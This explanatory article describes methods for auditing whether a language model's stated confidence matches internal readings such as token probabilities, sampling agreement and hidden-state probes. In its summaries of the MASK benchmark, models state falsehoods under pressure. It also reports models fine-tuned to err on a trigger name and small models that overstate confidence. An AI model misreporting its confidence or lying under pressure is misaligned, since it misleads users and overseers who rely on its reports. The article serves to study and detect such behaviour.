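# Checking a language model's stated confidence against its internal confidence when no answers are known

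## What the check is meant to catch

When asked how sure it is of an answer, a large language model can give a number ("95%"), a label ("high confidence") or a hedge ("I think"). This is its stated confidence. Researchers can also estimate the model's confidence without asking for it, using the probabilities it computes for each word, the numerical activity inside the network, or how often it repeats an answer when asked again. These estimates are internal readings. Comparing stated confidence with an internal reading for the same answer is a way to check whether a model reports its uncertainty accurately, and this check matters most when nobody can grade the answer.

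In a hypothetical case, a chemist asks a model which of two compounds will bind more tightly to a protein. The model answers compound A and says it is 95% sure. Nobody has run the experiment, so nobody can check the answer. An auditor with access to the network runs a probe, a small classifier trained on questions with known answers to predict whether the model is right. The probe gives a 60% chance that the answer is correct. The gap is the stated confidence minus the probe's estimate, which here is 35 percentage points.

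The 35-point gap alone does not establish that the model overstated its confidence, much less that it lied. To show overstatement, as the auditor would like to, the auditor must establish that the model's own computation put compound A's chances only slightly above even, and that the chemist should have read 60 instead of 95.

### Where the numbers come from

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them in light of the other tokens in the text. The lists that leave each layer are the hidden states, and these are what a probe takes as its input. After the last layer the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities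 that sum to 1. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, write it as

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where x_k is the logit of token k and T is the temperature, a setting the user picks. Suppose only the tokens "A" and "B" are in play, with logits of 2.4 and 2.0. At a temperature of 1, "A" gets a probability of 0.60. At 0.5 it gets 0.69, and at 2 it gets 0.55.

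The model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It generated the "95%" in the chemist's answer the same way, token by token. The process does not ensure that this figure matches the 0.60 probability the model gave to "A".

How a model was trained also matters. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Further training to follow instructions and please users produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so their answers and their confidence depend partly on that text.

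### Calibration and discrimination

When the correct answers are known, there are standard ways to grade a model's confidence scores. The scores are calibrated if 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. They discriminate if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Scores can be calibrated without discriminating. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6. If it gets six of ten questions right, its scores are calibrated but don't help identify the four mistakes.

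Three measures put numbers on this:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its size. Zero is best.
- The Brier score, as the tutorial *Brier score composition* (2015) explains, is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the score responds to both calibration and discrimination.
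- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect ranking.

Here are three ways of attaching confidence to the same ten answers, six of them right, with bins a tenth wide for ECE.

| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
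| 0.8 on five (four right), 0.4 on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 on the six right, 0.98 on the four wrong | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The bottom row ranks the answers perfectly and is still badly overconfident. The top row is the reverse.

Real scores are closer to the middle row. Yona and colleagues report that AUROC clusters between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, across methods and models. In their simulation, a model errs 25% of the time and has a calibrated confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% means discarding 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. So even from a good probe, a reading of 60% on the chemist's question is weak evidence about that particular answer.

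Calibration can get worse while discrimination improves. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that, on multiple-choice questions, instruction tuning made internal readings better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated.

### Three comparisons that are easy to run together

Weather forecasters faced this problem first. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment, from quality, the match between the forecast and the weather. A forecaster who privately expects rain but announces sunshine is inconsistent, even if the forecast turns out to be correct.

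A language model's report, its internal estimate and the truth can be compared in pairs. Comparing the report with the truth tests the calibration of stated confidence. Comparing the report with the internal estimate tests faithfulness, which Yona and colleagues score, roughly, as one minus the average distance between the two. Comparing the internal estimate with the truth tests how good the estimate was, whatever the model reported. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls the match between report and internal estimate "faithful calibration". The name is a little misleading, since a report can match the internal estimate without being calibrated in the ordinary sense.

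Suppose the chemist finally runs the experiment. There are four ways things could stand:

| | Compound A binds more tightly | Compound B binds more tightly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stated 95%, internal estimate 95%** | Faithful and right | Faithful and wrong |
| **Stated 95%, internal estimate 60%** | Unfaithful, right by luck | Unfaithful and wrong |

An answer key catches the errors in the right-hand column but misses the bottom-left case, where the model's report differs from its internal estimate but happens to be right. Comparing the report with the internal estimate catches both cases in the bottom row. It misses the top-right case, where the report matches the internal estimate and both are wrong. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes", and only more knowledge will fix them.

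Experiments have found something like the top-right cell. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 models. On one task, about humorous misspellings of names, the two rose and fell together unusually well while accuracy was relatively low. The researchers guess that both followed how familiar the written name looked. They measured agreement between the two kinds of confidence separately from calibration, and warn that "neither measurement enables the other."

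The best-known experiment that measures honesty separately from accuracy tests statements of fact, not confidence levels. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 examples, each with a prompt that pressures the model to state a falsehood and neutral questions about the same fact. If the model answered the neutral questions consistently, those answers counted as its belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicted them counted as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). A test of accuracy alone would have shown improvement and missed the decline in honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

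### A misreport is not yet a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying. Someone makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. For the chemist's model to have lied about its confidence, it would have to believe that it was not 95% sure and give that figure to convince the chemist that it was. A gap of 35 points is relevant, at most, to the belief condition and provides no evidence of intention. Even Ren and colleagues, who speak of lies, built the intent to mislead into their scenarios and did not test for it.

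A misreport is a stated confidence that differs from the estimate the model's own computation supports, whether or not anything in the model aims to mislead. A fuel gauge stuck at full misreports in the same sense.

Small models often report nearly the same confidence whatever the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked simply for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their hidden states still carry usable information about confidence, but the output doesn't reflect it faithfully, which the paper calls a "readout failure". This is a widespread misreport, but it would be odd to call it lying, because a figure that hardly varies from question to question isn't evidence of an intention about any of them.

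"Honest uncertainty" is harder to define. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks for it in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), under the heading "Calibrated". Claude's uncertainty should rest on evidence and sound reasoning, and Claude should avoid conveying beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has." The first requirement concerns the world, while the second concerns the model and assumes that the model has some actual level of confidence.

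Researchers disagree about whether a language model has an internal confidence at all. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but they find the evidence inconclusive and add that the usual measurements might miss degrees of belief even if they exist. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the practical worry that a model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's or an animal's do, and that changing the prompt easily alters them.

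*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best evidence that models have an internal confidence that their stated confidence can match. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then fitted a single number to each case to represent the model's degree of belief, and tested whether a number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others. For the most capable models, this number ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weak models did much worse.

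This is of limited help to the auditor. Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's beliefs from its answers and choices, and did not look for them in hidden states. They also found that in the best models, a single stated probability recovers over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inferred belief. So if a probe on such a model disagrees with the stated probability, the stated probability is not necessarily wrong.

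Honest uncertainty can also be defined more narrowly, in a way that avoids the dispute about machine belief. Yona and colleagues say that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. Anyone can check this by asking the model again.

### The proposal, and what it assumes

Faithfulness can be checked without knowing the right answers. The auditor needs only the model to find out whether 95% matches what it computed. The chemist would need many experiments to find out whether 95% was the right confidence to have, since one result is compatible with almost any percentage. Yona and colleagues describe matching an output to an internal state as a closed problem, because everything it refers to is inside the system. Faithfulness can also be checked one answer at a time, whereas calibration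 is a property of large batches of answers.

This comparison usually can't be made for human experts. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) evaluated 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City. They could not assess Murphy's consistency, the match between forecasts and forecasters' judgments, because they had no access to those judgments. An auditor with a model's weights can at least try to examine its internal confidence. If the proposal works, it will help where oversight is weakest, on forecasts and research questions whose answers nobody yet has.

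One of the check's two assumptions is that the internal reading measures the model's own estimate. There is some reason to doubt this for each kind of reading. Token probabilities are assigned to individual tokens rather than to the claims a model is confident in. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability on "Yes" and a 12% probability on "probably" into one degree of belief. Zhang and colleagues use token probabilities throughout but decline to treat them as the truth about a model's uncertainty. A probe learns to predict whether answers are right, but it may do so from features of the question that the model doesn't use to reach its answer. With reasoning models, it is also unclear which estimate to read. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities the models then stated came from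 differences in the reasoning they had written.

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each of a hundred answers, 95 of them are right, and a probe gives 60% for every one. The model's stated confidence is accurate, but to an auditor without an answer key it would appear overstated on all hundred answers. An auditor who had the key would discard the probe instead.

The other assumption is that the model's stated confidence is meant to convey the same quantity that the internal reading measures. Anthropic exempts "performative" assertions from its honesty norms, such as a persuasive essay written on request, and a confident tone there isn't meant to convey the model's estimate. Hedges are also hard to compare with a reading, because readers understand them too variably and too vaguely for any single number to capture, as Terranova and colleagues argue from work in seven languages. Even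 two percentages can measure different things. Suppose the model's 95% is the rate at which it would name compound A again, and the probe's 60% is the rate at which answers like this one turn out right. Both figures can then be accurate, and the 35-point gap between them is not evidence of a misreport.

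## Reading token probabilities and stated confidence for the same answer

The two figures in the chemist's case are comparable only if both measure the model's confidence that compound A really binds more tightly. How closely each figure measures this depends on how the auditor obtains it.

### Token probabilities

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. The auditor lists the options with letters, stops the model where it is about to write its choice, and reads the softmax probability of each letter. Some probability goes to tokens that aren't options, so the auditor divides by the total for the options:

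P(A) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that a base model with 52 billion parameters was well calibrated when it chose from listed options. The model has to see the options first. Otherwise it splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The result also depends on which options are listed, and replacing one of them with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

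For an answer in free text, the auditor multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

Multiplying the token probabilities gives long answers tiny values, so researchers often use the length-normalised likelihood, which is the geometric mean (p_1 × … × p_n)^(1/n). Another option is to use only the probabilities of the tokens that state the result, such as "35" at the end of a worked solution.

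*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared three confidence measures on GPT-3: the product of the token probabilities, their geometric mean, and the probability of the result tokens alone. On school maths problems, of which GPT-3 got 12% right with the prompt used, ECE was 0.08 for the product, 0.36 for the result tokens and 0.72 for the geometric mean. AUROC was about 0.70 for all three. The product looks well calibrated here largely because products are small and GPT-3 was usually wrong. On business ethics questions, where GPT-3 got 61% right, the product had the worst ECE of the three.

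P(True) is closer to what the chemist wants to know. The auditor shows the model the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to the option for "True". Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, with typical values near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them improved its judgment of short answers.

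They also looked briefly at models trained further on human feedback, whose multiple-choice probabilities were far too extreme. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. With two options, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86.

When wording varies too much for token probabilities to be useful, the auditor can ask the question M times and count how often the model repeats its original answer:

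agreement = (number of samples that match the original answer) / M

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the school maths problems and got an AUROC of 0.93 using five samples, compared with 0.55 using stated confidence. Further samples helped less and less.

Someone still has to decide which answers match. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, add up the probabilities within each cluster, and compute the entropy of the result:

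H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c. This is semantic entropy. It is zero when every sample means the same thing and rises as the meanings spread out. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary. A model that makes the same mistake every time has zero entropy, so the method misses it. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out another omission: semantic entropy measures the spread of one given model's answers and leaves out uncertainty about the model itself, which is very hard to estimate at this size.

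Suppose the chemist's model writes "Compound A." as three tokens with probabilities of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.75, and six of ten samples favour compound A while four favour B. With made-up numbers for the other readings, the auditor gets this:

| Reading | Calculation | Result | Gap from a stated 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option letters | 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) | 0.60 | 35 points |
| Product of tokens | 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.75 | 0.36 | 59 points |
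| Geometric mean | 0.36^(1/3) | 0.71 | 24 points |
| P(True) | 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) | 0.70 | 25 points |
| Sampling agreement | 6 / 10 | 0.60 | 35 points |
| Semantic entropy | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) | 0.67 (maximum for two meanings: 0.69) | Not a probability |

For this one answer from one model, the gap between stated and internal confidence ranges from 24 to 59 points, depending on how internal confidence is measured. Including the full stop's probability lowers the product of the token probabilities from 0.48 to 0.36, even though the full stop has no bearing on the chemistry. Semantic entropy can't be used to calculate a gap, because it describes the question and would be the same if the model had answered B. The auditor can instead use the share of samples in the same cluster as the answer, which is sampling agreement.

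### Stated confidence

The most direct method is to ask the model for a number. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models for their "best guess and the probability that it is correct". Asking ChatGPT for four guesses, each with a probability, cut its ECE on a set of science exam questions from 0.23 to 0.07. On the same questions, asking for one guess and then, in a separate turn, its probability raised the ECE to 0.34.

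A model can also state its confidence by picking a label from a list that runs from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". Tian and colleagues converted these labels to probabilities in two ways. The first used a survey in which 123 people said what probability each label conveyed. The second used the model's accuracy when it chose each label on separate questions with known answers. For GPT-4 on the science questions, the accuracy-based conversion reduced ECE from 0.15 to 0.03. The survey is still the better choice for an audit, because the audit is about what the model's report conveys to a reader, and the accuracy-based numbers correct that report.

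If the model answers in prose, a second language model can act as a judge and score how confident the answer would sound to a reader, based on hedges like "I think". The judge shouldn't see the model's internal confidence or the correct answer. The auditor should compare some of the judge's scores with scores from people, since readers differ on what a hedge means.

Instead of asking for the model's confidence, the auditor can also let it choose between answering and passing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and a pass earns nothing. If the model's confidence is p, its expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p), so it should answer only if p is above k / (1 + k). That threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. If the chemist's model answers at the first penalty and passes at the second, its choices imply a confidence between 75% and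 90%, regardless of the number it states. This only works if the model is trying to maximise its score.

### Why the numbers bunch up, and a partial remedy

Stated percentages are much coarser than they look. Xiong and colleagues found that most were between 80% and 100% and that models preferred multiples of five. In one test, GPT-4 gave 100% for every answer and was right 94% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was therefore only 0.06, but its stated confidence couldn't be used to tell wrong answers from right ones because it was the same for both.

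More recent models also do this. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, label 872 movie reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. This leaves a user with few places to set a cutoff. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate, but reaching 98% meant discarding 39.7%, because there was no cutoff in between.

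Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the digits it could have written instead. The expected value is

Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

with d running from 0 to 9. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7, 8 with probability 0.2 and 6 with probability 0.1, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The tens contribute 85 and the units 4, so the expected confidence is 89 where the model printed 95. This is an approximation, since the probabilities for the units digit assume the tens digit that the model actually wrote. The formula also has no place for 100.

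The method gave Qwen3-32B at least 630 different values on each of four datasets, compared with at most 12 for the printed numbers. With these finer values, discarding only 28.1% of the movie-review answers was enough to reach 98% accuracy on the rest. On average, though, the method was only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changed. The expected value also can't serve as the internal reading, because it uses the token probabilities of the confidence report, not those of the answer. The auditor should check the printed 95, since that is the number the user saw.

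Coarse scores can also distort comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues ranked five methods by how accuracy rises as a user discards the least confident answers. Sampling agreement used four samples, so it offered only a few cutoffs. It ranked first when they drew straight lines between those cutoffs and last when they used steps, which reflect the choices available to a user.

### The same answer in a different prompt

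The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, covering trivia, school science, common misconceptions and academic subjects. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 questions. Given Tian and colleagues' prompt, each model produced a short answer and a probability that the answer was correct. Kim and Kang then computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities in three contexts, keeping the answer, its stated probability and its correctness label fixed.

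| Text before the answer | Average token score | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare question, with "Answer:" ending the user's message | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Bare question, with "Answer:" starting the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Original prompt, with "Guess:" starting the model's reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence was the same in every context, with an ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702. It therefore ranked answers better than token probabilities in the first two contexts and worse in the third. Rescaling the scores could not produce that reversal, because AUROC depends only on their order.

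The similar ECEs in the table are misleading because the average token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question, but above accuracy in all 20 in the original prompt. Within a setting, moving from the bare question to the original prompt changed the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probability by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average difference itself (0.304). For AUROC, the average change was 0.189, larger than the average difference of 0.145. On each measure, whether stated confidence or token probability did better switched in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only switches that the statistical intervals support.

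Most of this shift came from the instructions. Moving "Answer:" into the reply made little difference, but telling the model to give only a short guess made a large one, even without a request for a probability. A likely reason is that a model given only a question tends to start a full sentence, so a name on its own gets a low probability because of style. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller when models chose among lettered options, except in Qwen3.5-9B, one of the five models. Auditors should probably use multiple-choice questions when they can.

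The token score also depends on which string the auditor scores. Some evaluations score the reference answer instead of the model's own. With the original prompt, this lowered the average token score from 0.732 to 0.273 but slightly improved AUROC. The score then looks more useful, but it no longer applies to the answer the model gave. This approach also can't be used on the chemist's question, which has no reference answer.

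Marking answers by exact match, instead of accepting those that contain the right string, also changed the comparison of ECEs, by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 in the original prompt.

### Rating an answer that someone else supplied

Kim and Kang also placed other answers after "Guess:" and had the models write only the probability. These answers were correct reference answers, plausible mistakes that another model had made on the same question, or correct answers to unrelated questions. The models weren't told where an answer came from.

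Stated confidence averaged 0.18 for the answers to unrelated questions, so it can fall when an answer is absurd. It averaged 0.76 for plausible wrong answers. Across 12,540 pairs of answers to the same question, it averaged only 0.056 higher for the reference answer than for the plausible wrong answer. The two answers tied in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received the higher rating in 22%.

Wording affected scores more than correctness did. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the main form of the correct answer scored 0.114 higher than the first listed alternative, though both were correct. When Kim and Kang used that alternative as the reference, plausible wrong answers scored slightly higher than the correct answer.

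On questions a model had answered incorrectly, it rated its own wrong answer 0.044 higher than another model's wrong answer and about the same as the correct answer. Supplying the answer did not cause this pattern, since giving a model its own answer back changed its average confidence by at most 0.022 in any setting.

These results suggest that asking the chemist's model to rate "compound A" and "compound B" in turn, then comparing the ratings, may not separate them well. Both are plausible, so both might get about 80%. The experiment covers short answers in English from open models that did not reason first, so larger commercial models may separate the two better.

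### Why the early studies disagreed

Tian and colleagues (2023) reported that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, often with half the expected calibration error. Xiong and colleagues (2023, final version 2024) found that token probabilities did slightly better than stated confidence, and that agreement among sampled answers did better still. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what each group measured.

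Tian and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities from most of the models they tested, so they compared stated confidence with the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer, which they called "model probability". Their main result was about calibration. For GPT-4 on trivia, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02, compared with 0.08 for sampling, but sampling was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

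Xiong and colleagues' results fit this pattern when the prompts match. They asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses, as Tian and colleagues had, and its stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.18 across five datasets. Agreement among five samples was about as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.19, and was better at finding mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.65 for stated confidence. The result that favoured token probabilities came from GPT-3 alone, and neither token probabilities nor stated confidence did well on that model.

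Later work did not settle on a standard method. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 comparisons from 12 studies and found that researchers stated the context in which they took the internal reading for only 11 of them. Six of those 11 used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five used one that did.

### What outsiders can still read, and the problem with reasoning models

Anyone who can query a commercial model can get its stated confidence and its sampling agreement. They can also estimate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly and counting the answers, as Tian and colleagues did. Token probabilities, which APIs return as logarithms called logprobs, are harder to get.

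Merdjanovska and colleagues could not get token probabilities for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* warns that supported settings vary by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. On OpenAI's forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error returned for logprobs requests to reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. A developer writing in *GPT-5.1/5.2* got logprobs from those two models with reasoning switched off, but not when also forcing the output into a fixed format.

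Google introduced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Access has since become inconsistent. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user called J_Kvt reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users say requests for logprobs worked on preview models until the service began rejecting them.

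These are mostly users' reports about particular versions, and all three companies have released newer models since. The auditor should send a test request before planning to use token probabilities. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the auditor can take every reading in this section.

For a model that reasons first, losing the answer-token probability matters less than it might seem. By the time the model writes its answer, its reasoning has usually settled what the answer will be. The token probability then measures how firmly the answer follows from that piece of reasoning, and leaves out the chance that another run would have reasoned its way elsewhere. The quantity the auditor wants averages over possible lines of reasoning r:

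P(A | question) = Σ_r P(r | question) × P(A | question, r)

Suppose the chemist's model reasons to compound A in six of ten runs and to compound B in the other four. In each run, it gives its final choice a probability of 0.99 and the other compound 0.01. An auditor who reads only one run sees 0.99 for the chosen compound, but the average probability for compound A over all ten runs is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60.

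Merdjanovska and colleagues' results fit this account. With reasoning on, the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's answer-token probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to chance. The AUROC of its stated confidence stayed at 0.66, and that of agreement among four samples rose from 0.573 to 0.622. Sampling whole runs is the better way to measure internal confidence in such models, though it takes several times as much compute.

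The auditor must also decide whether the model can see its reasoning when it rates the answer. If it can, it rates the answer together with the argument for it, rather than the answer alone. Xiong and colleagues had the model rate its answer in a fresh session, without the reasoning, because people often spot errors more easily in others' answers than in their own. On GPT-4, this was the most consistent improvement over simply asking the model for its confidence. But a fresh session produces a new rating instead of testing the one the user saw. When a provider hides the reasoning, an outsider can't recreate the original context.

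### A protocol for one answer

1. Write down the event in a sentence that could turn out true or false, such as "Compound A binds to this protein more tightly than compound B."
2. Run the model with the prompt that real users will use. Save the full prompt, the settings, any visible reasoning and the exact answer.
3. Take the stated confidence from that same output. If the model gives none, ask in the next turn with everything still in view, and record that this was a follow-up.
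4. If token probabilities are available and the model did not reason first, read them for the exact answer it gave, in the prompt that produced it. Use lettered options where possible. For free text, record how the token probabilities were combined.
5. Ask for P(True) about the same answer string, using the same wording for every question.
6. Sample at least ten complete runs, including the reasoning, and group the answers by meaning. Record the share that agrees with the original answer.
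7. Calculate a separate gap for each reading, without averaging the readings together. Before treating any of them as a probability of being right, calibrate it on questions with known answers, in the same prompt. When Kim and Kang moved such a calibration from one prompt to another, the Brier score got worse in all 20 settings.

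## Training a probe on hidden states and testing what it reads

An auditor can get token probabilities and repeated samples directly from the model, but has to train a probe before using it. The probe's 60% for the chemist's question means little unless you know what the auditor trained it on.

### The recipe

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the chemist's, such as pairs of compounds whose binding other laboratories have measured.
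2. Put them to the model with the prompt that real users will use, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. For each answer, save the hidden state at one chosen layer and token. This is a list of a few thousand numbers, h.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the mark from h.
5. Test it on questions that played no part in the fitting.

The probe's estimate is

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

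where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A weighted sum of 0.405 gives the chemist's 60%. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sum penalises confident misses, and the last term, called regularisation, keeps the weights small.

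Probes need that last term because they usually have far more weights than training examples. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used 444 programming tasks and hidden states of 2,560 numbers each. At that ratio, an unpenalised probe can usually fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many researchers also compress the hidden states first with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the states vary most. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reduces 2,048 numbers to 16, and fits the PCA only on the training questions so that no information leaks from the test questions. When a question has several answers in the data, they should all be on the same side of the train-test split, as in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*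 (2026). Otherwise the probe can score well by recognising questions from its training data.

### Choosing the token, the layer and the target

A probe at the last token of the prompt predicts, before the model has written anything, whether it will get the question right. Kadavath and colleagues called this P(IK), for "I know". The programming study probed the same token and got an AUROC of 0.881. But the prediction can't depend on which answer the model then gives. If the chemist's model names compound A in six runs and compound B in four, the probe gives the same figure in all ten.

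A stated confidence of 95% refers to one particular answer, so the auditor should normally take the probe's reading at the end of that answer. The reading is also more informative there. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained ordinary probes on hidden states from before and after the answer in three models, then tested them on two sets of hard science questions. The AUROC was higher after the answer in all six combinations of model and question set, by 0.02 to 0.27.

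To choose a layer, *LUMOS* (2026) fits a separate probe at every layer and keeps the one with the best AUROC on a development set, which has to be separate from the final test questions. Middle layers are a sensible starting point when the auditor distrusts the model's output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually still recovered the model's latent knowledge.

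The auditor must also decide what the probe should predict. Correctness of the single answer is the usual target. Another is accuracy over repeated samples, a fraction t between 0 and 1, for which ridge regression is the simple choice. It minimises

Σ (t − w · h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

and the auditor clips any prediction that falls outside the range. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), the match between predicted and actual accuracy over repeated runs gave Brier scores from 0.157 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion.

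A probe can also be trained to predict how much a model's sampled answers agree, which requires no answer key. Hager and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Kossen and colleagues trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from unannotated text. Like semantic entropy itself, such a probe misses mistakes that the model repeats every time.

### The labels come from other questions

An auditor can use a correctness probe to check the model's stated confidence on the chemist's question without knowing the answer. To train the probe, however, the auditor needed the correct answer to every question in the training set.

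The 60% means roughly that, among the labeled answers whose hidden states gave the same weighted sum, about 60% were right. It applies to the chemist's question only if hidden states and correctness are related in the same way there, and the reading alone is not enough to confirm this. Testing how well probes carry over to forecasts, for instance, requires waiting for the outcomes.

### Attempts to do without labels

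Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, hoped to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It subtracts the average hidden state of each group, so that the word itself is no longer the obvious difference. Then it looks for a probe that minimises

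[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's probabilities that each text is true. The first term wants the two to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. The estimate for "Yes" is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no).

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Misleading examples in the prompt cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed about as accurate.

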